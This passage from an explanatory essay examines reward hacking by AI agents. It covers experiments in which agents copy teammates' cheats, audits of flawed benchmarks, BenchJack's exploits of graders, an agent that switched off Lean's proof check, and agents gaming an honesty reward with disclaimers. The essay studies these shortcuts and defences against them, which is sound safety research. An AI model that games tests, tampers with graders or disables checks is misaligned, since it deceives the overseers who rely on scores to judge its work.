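That contrast exaggerates the change in propensity because the record also gave the agents a working cheat, so it raised both f and t in the formula. Some of Vaid's other conditions separate the two effects. Of 68 agents with an empty record, 4 cheated, compared with 30 of 68 who worked alone but had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. This message contained no code to copy, so it must have worked mostly by making the agents more willing to cheat, though it also confirmed that a cheat would succeed.

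In another experiment, all the agents could see the same cheat, and Vaid changed only the account of it in the record. When the teammate's code was recorded as accepted, 96% of agents cheated. When an added line reported that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate, 68% did. Because the cheat was equally visible in both conditions, the 28-point drop was a change in t. Most agents still cheated in the second condition, which suggests that seeing working code matters a good deal, however it is labelled.

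The models responded very differently to a single accepted cheat:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Without an example to copy, the older GPT-4.1 cheated about half as often as GPT-5.6 Terra. After seeing how to cheat, GPT-4.1 did so considerably more often. It may therefore have cheated less at first partly because it didn't think of the cheat, rather than because it was more reluctant. The increase could also mean that GPT-4.1 is more easily swayed by its teammates.

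Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It had been shown how to cheat, so it probably didn't refrain for lack of ability. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from its teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Both are reasons not to judge a developer's whole approach by one model in one setting.

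Sharing work also changes what f means. If each agent has a 1% chance of finding a shortcut on its own, the chance that at least one of 256 agents finds it is about 92%, and the others then only have to copy it. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, one of which always cheated, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Shortcuts evidently don't always spread, though, because on a second problem none of the other 3,055 agents cheated, even with a cheater still in the network.

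### A test that could settle the question

The evidence that f rises with capability is reasonably good, at least for shortcuts that take skill. The evidence on t is mixed, and most of it comes from models whose developers trained them differently. Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking during reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, but this is a judgement from its own experience, and it has not published measurements of how much harder.

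The quality of the experiments is also a problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", meaning that it has some support but the studies have serious limitations. The base rates were low, and nobody had confirmed that the behaviour emerges under natural conditions. Later incidents have made the doubt about natural conditions less pressing, but the review's criticism of artificial settings also applies to CheatBench and to Vaid's faulty tests.

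A better experiment would give several sizes of the same model the same alignment training. But if the reinforcement learning tasks contain loopholes, the larger models may find more of them during training, collect more reward for using them and end up with a higher propensity. That would be a real but indirect effect of capability, and developers could prevent it by fixing the tasks. Training one set of models on tasks with known loopholes and another on carefully checked tasks would show how much of any difference in t arises this way.

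The experiment would also have to measure finding and taking separately, because looking only at runs in which an agent happens to find a shortcut can overstate how often it would take one. Suppose that in half of its runs an agent looks for shortcuts, finds one 80% of the time and always takes it. In the other half it doesn't look, comes across one 20% of the time and never takes it. The agent finds a shortcut in 50% of all runs and takes one in 40%, so t appears to be 80%. If the researchers showed it the shortcut in every run, it would cheat in only 50%. CheatBench's finding that newer models cheat more often after discovering a clue could partly reflect this kind of selection. Some runs should therefore leave the agent to find the shortcut by itself, while others put it in plain view without suggesting that the agent may use it.

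Both the tasks and the shortcuts would need to match each model's ability. If every model worked on tasks it could solve honestly about half the time, a stronger model wouldn't look better just because the tasks were easy for it. The shortcuts should range from ones any of the models could use to ones only the strongest could.

Answering this question would also take many more runs than most current benchmarks use. If an agent cheats in 10 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 30% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15%, researchers would need nearly 700 runs of each model. At the $5 to $50 per run that Thaman reports for leading models, comparing two of them would cost about $7,000 to $70,000.

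## Whether an objective can be made airtight in practice

Developers can also try to repair an objective's flaws before an agent finds them. Suppose an objective has 20 flaws, and an agent has a 1% chance of finding each one in a given run, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A more capable agent with a 10% chance of finding each flaw will find at least one in about 88% of runs. If the developers repair 18 of the 20 flaws, the more capable agent's chance of finding at least one falls to 19%, about the same as the weaker agent's chance before the repairs.

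So repair can offset ability, as long as the list of flaws stays the same. But suppose the stronger agent can also find ten flaws that the weaker agent could not, and nobody has repaired them because no agent had ever used them. The stronger agent now faces 12 flaws and has a 72% chance of finding at least one. The room for error also shrinks as agents improve. An agent that finds any given flaw half the time has a 50% chance of finding a shortcut even if only one flaw is left unrepaired.

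Developers can also use capable agents to look for flaws. If they have the stronger agent search the original objective 50 times before anyone relies on it, each of the 20 flaws has about a 0.5% chance of escaping every search, and an average of 0.1 flaws would remain. This estimate is optimistic because repeated searches by one model will tend to miss the same flaws. Any flaw the searching agent isn't capable of finding will also remain until a stronger agent comes along.

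### How often reviewed objectives are wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The agent gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and its solution has to pass tests the agent can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates. Three software engineers reviewed each candidate independently, and OpenAI dropped those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

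OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so that share doesn't apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark. The faulty problems make up at least about 16% of the full set, since the audit didn't cover the other 362.

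Most of these faults made the tests too demanding. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test loaded a function by a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out. One original fix addressed three reported bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

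OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In the audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

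The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, which is more than the share of sound tasks on either count, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. A model may guess or remember what an unfair test requires. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it recalled a later release of the software, which included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted. The resulting code may work, but remembering the answer is a shortcut because the benchmark is meant to measure skill.

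Even mathematics problems with definite answers can contain errors after experts have vetted them. FrontierMath consists of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final figure, after the June update, at 42%. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. This suggests that the errors had mostly made the benchmark reject correct answers, although removing faulty problems could also raise scores.

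### Rejecting good work and accepting bad work

A grader that accepts work that doesn't achieve the goal gives an agent a shortcut, while one that rejects correct work makes the agent look worse than it is. These faults are easy to confuse. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as evidence that flawed tests could pass incorrect solutions, but the audit found tests that fail correct ones.

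On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI counted the second kind of fault separately. Its agents found that 4.1% of the tasks (30) had tests too thin to catch an incomplete solution, while the human engineers put the figure at 9.4% (69). Both counts are far below the total number of broken tasks. Simple answer-checking can also accept wrong answers. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a task in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, where an agent asked how long a route would take answered "45 + 8 minutes". The grader accepted this, although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

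Unfair tests can still lead to shortcuts indirectly, since agents often cheat when honest work can't succeed, as they did in ExploitGym and CheatBench. If developers loosen an unfair test to accept every correct solution, they may also let a shortcut through, and if they tighten it to exclude the shortcut, they may reject honest work they hadn't thought of.

### Full marks without solving a task

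A team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how high an agent could score without doing any of the work. In April 2026 it reported on eight agent benchmarks chosen for their influence. Its program solved none of the tasks but scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, almost 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and 73% on OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

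The May paper by Wang and colleagues covers ten benchmarks that leading developers use regularly or that are among the newest for coding. Their tool, BenchJack, is a coding agent that studies how a benchmark computes its score, checks the design against a list of eight kinds of flaw, and writes a program to collect as many points as possible. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model under test. BenchJack's programs got close to full marks on nine of the ten benchmarks. The score on OSWorld was now above 90%, so the new search apparently found a shortcut that the April search had missed.

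BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The most damaging were basic design mistakes, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment, or trusting a test result that the agent could have altered. The opening calculation is therefore a simplification because it treats its 20 flaws as equal, when fixing one flaw that affects every task may achieve more than fixing dozens that each affect one.

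Neither sample was random, and BenchJack was deliberately looking for shortcuts. The results show that popular benchmarks contain shortcuts that a current coding agent can find, but they can't show how often agents being tested use them.

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) assembled 456 human-reviewed runs from more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks, and 69% of the 456 contained reward hacking. The collection includes exploits that somebody had elicited as well as ones that arose naturally, so 69% is not a rate for agents in general. The roughly 315 runs with reward hacking are about 1% of the 31,000, so the share among all the runs could be anything from about 1% upwards.

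The agents typically did some legitimate work before turning to an exploit. Other runs on the same flawed tasks were honest. In one task, agents had to match records that belonged together in a telecommunications dataset. One agent wrote a program to match them using the data it was given, while another found the answers online and converted them to the required format. Both received full marks, so it is impossible to tell from the score or the flaw in the task which agent did the work.

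### When a repair leads to another shortcut

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the phrase "nearest unblocked strategy" for a problem with fixing objectives one flaw at a time. If developers forbid an agent's preferred strategy but leave its reasons for using that strategy unchanged, it will tend to switch to the most similar strategy that the new rule doesn't cover.

Suppose the agent that has to speed up a program can score 10 with its best honest solution, and 11, 10.8, 10.5 or 9 with four shortcuts. If the developers block the best shortcut, the agent moves to the next best. After three repairs, only the shortcut that scores 9 remains, so the agent does the work honestly. The objective still has a flaw, but an agent that seeks a high score has no reason to exploit it. The developers would need only two repairs if the honest solution scored 10.6, but four if it still scored 10 and the agent discovered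 a new shortcut that scored 12.

Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they had a coding agent repair the ten benchmarks. The original exploits then scored almost nothing, but BenchJack found new ones in the repaired versions. The share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. The other six included SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers think some of these designs need rebuilding, because a patch can't separate an agent from a grader that runs in the same process.

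After up to three rounds of repair and attack, BenchJack could exploit under 10% of the tasks on each of the four better-designed benchmarks, and none on WebArena and OSWorld. This is the best evidence that repeated repair can work, though a stronger attacker might find exploits that BenchJack missed. SWE-bench Pro, also among the four, became much harder to tamper with, but about 30% of its tasks are still broken for other reasons.

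Adding a reward for good behaviour creates a new objective with its own flaws. Phan and colleagues summarise a case from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Anthropic rolled back a training run. The agents had learned to address reviewers not mentioned in their instructions, and to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Disclaimers are a reasonable proxy for honesty as long as agents add them only when unsure. Once disclaimers earn reward, an agent can attach them to everything, and readers can no longer tell which ones matter.

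Blocking one shortcut can also push an agent toward a more harmful one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had passed over a much simpler way to get full marks because they believed a check would catch it. No such check existed, but a real one could have the same effect if it blocked false answers but not attacks on the grader. Developers therefore need to consider what an agent will do after a shortcut is blocked, especially if the task has no honest solution.

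Sometimes it is better to drop the task. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour. Removing an environment leaves the agent no other shortcut to find there, but the agent also misses any useful skill it would have learned.

### Telling the agent not to cheat

A short instruction such as "Don't cheat!" may cover shortcuts that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on a list of ways to cheat. Phan and colleagues tested this on CheatBench by adding one of two reminders to the end of each prompt. The first told the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work. The second was "Don't cheat!" (with slightly different wording in the sycophancy tests). They averaged the scores across the ten categories.

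| Model | No reminder | "Don't cheat!" | "Own work" reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% | 79.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 17.0% | 22.0% |

With reminders, GPT-6 Astra almost stopped cheating, while Gemini 3.8 Flash kept cheating in most categories and scored slightly worse with the "own work" reminder. The averages don't show some odd differences between categories. Without a reminder, Gemini looked at the hidden scoring criteria in every run of the drawing competition. With "Don't cheat!", it never did, but it still cheated in every run of the mathematics and protein design tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 stopped cheating completely in six categories but still cheated in 60% of its mathematics runs.

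The reminders left the flaws in place and mainly changed the agents' willingness to exploit them. Reminders can be compared with repairs by treating the scores as rough propensities to cheat, although the scores also depend on whether an agent finds the shortcut. In the opening example, the stronger agent finds at least one of the 20 flaws in 88% of runs. With Astra's propensity, it would cheat in about 42% of runs. Repairing 18 of the flaws would cut that to 9%, and saying "Don't cheat!" would cut it to about 2%. With Gemini's propensity, it would cheat in 66% of runs. The repairs would cut that to 14%, but the reminder would cut it only to 52%.

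Instructions work very well on agents that already tend to follow them, and repairs help with the others. A year earlier, METR found that telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped on one task, so a developer can't assume a reminder will work on a particular model without testing it. Instructions are also a weaker defence during reinforcement learning. If an agent ignores the reminder and cheats successfully, a flawed grader still rewards it, and training may teach it to disregard such reminders.

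The description of a task can matter as much as an explicit ban. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess evaluation by Dean Valentine in which the agent plays against a strong chess program and can secretly consult another. The original prompt said the test would measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to refer to chess ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero.

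Each model played only 20 games with each prompt, but a fall from 18 games to 3 is far too large to be chance. The new sentence doesn't forbid anything. Phan and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that the original task was obviously impossible, since no agent can beat a leading chess program through its own play, and that this made it unclear what people expected of the agents. On that view, some of the behaviour in the original test came from a reasonable reading of a confusing request, and a developer could remove much of the cheating by asking for something the agent can do.

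### What formal checking can guarantee

Winning was a complete objective for AlphaGo because the rules of Go were fixed and AlphaGo could only make moves on the board. An agent that plays chess from inside a computer environment can also run programs, including one that chooses its moves, and the rules of chess don't specify who must choose them. An objective that is airtight for one agent can therefore have loopholes for another agent with more tools.

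Formal proof is the other main case where checking can be close to airtight. Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel rejects mistaken proofs, including persuasive ones that might well fool a human reader or a model acting as grader. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems, all unsolved as of August 2026, from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. Because the problems are open, the system also can't look up a published solution.

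Lean's kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement somebody wrote, which may differ from the one the mathematician had in mind. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, because natural numbers can't be negative. If a translator overlooks this, the formal statement may have a simple proof or counterexample that has no bearing on the original problem. A system that finds either one has met the stated objective. The only defence is for people who understand the original problem to read the formal version carefully, and the errors in FrontierMath show that expert review can miss a lot.

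The kernel also has to check the proof. In one task that Zheng and colleagues describe, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, and a separate system rebuilt the whole project from scratch before checking the result. The agent's submission contained a setting that switched off the kernel's check, so it received full marks for an invalid proof. Lean's logic was sound, but the developers had let the agent submit part of the checker's configuration along with its proof.

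Zheng and colleagues use formal methods to protect the path from an agent's actions to its score. They describe seven requirements for a trustworthy evaluation. A program can check six of them, such as whether hidden answers stay hidden, against a mathematical model of the process. The seventh is whether the outcome means what people intended, which they leave to human judgment. They also examined six standard ways of isolating an agent. Running the grader in a separate environment removed most of the exposure under four of the requirements, but no method helped with the seventh.

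For example, the agent that downloaded the telecommunications answers submitted a correct file in the right format through the permitted channel, and nobody could tell from the file how the agent had produced it. To find out, someone had to look at what the agent had downloaded and recognise it as the answers. In a different task, downloading reference material could be what the user wanted.

Formal methods can also cover ordinary software. A proof can establish that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which no number of tests can do. That would rule out a table of stored answers like the one in SpecBench, provided the specification covers all inputs. But the specification is still a stated objective, and it can leave out speed, security or anything else its writer forgot. Formal proof therefore moves the risk from the grader to the specification, which is a gain when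 the specification is much shorter than the program and people can read it. For example, the specification for a sorting program can be a rule that the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order.

### Good enough for a given agent and stake

For most purposes, an objective can have flaws and still be good enough, as long as they cause less harm than people are prepared to accept. For an agent that takes at most one shortcut per task, the expected harm per task is its shortcut rate (f × t) multiplied by the average harm per shortcut. The rate depends on the agent, and the harm depends on what the agent has access to, so the same objective can be good enough for one agent or job and not for another.

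Suppose an agent tidies up code and takes a shortcut in 2% of its tasks, and each shortcut takes someone ten minutes to fix. The expected loss is 12 seconds per task, which hardly matters if the agent saves half an hour each time. If the same agent maintains a company's live database, and each shortcut leads to 1,000 hours of repairs, the expected loss is 20 hours per task. The rate would have to fall to one shortcut in 300,000 tasks to bring this down to 12 seconds.

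Testing can show that an agent takes shortcuts in fewer than 2% of tasks, but it can hardly show that the rate is below one in 300,000. If an agent completes about 150 test tasks without a shortcut, its developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. The same confidence in the lower rate would require about 900,000 runs without a shortcut. At $5 a run, the low end of what Thaman reports for leading models, that would cost $4.5 million. The result would hold only if the agent behaved the same way in real use as in the tests, and if the testers recognised every shortcut.

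When the stakes are high, limiting the harm is therefore usually more practical than trying to prove that the objective has no flaws. A company can give the agent a copy of the database instead of the original, or require a person to approve any change that can't be undone. If a reliable backup reduced the harm from each shortcut from 1,000 hours to one, a rate of one shortcut in 300 runs would be low enough, and about 900 runs without a shortcut could establish that rate.

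The company would need to run those tests again before switching to a new model, even if the objective and the safeguards stayed the same. A stronger model might find flaws that the old one missed, or respond differently to the same instructions.
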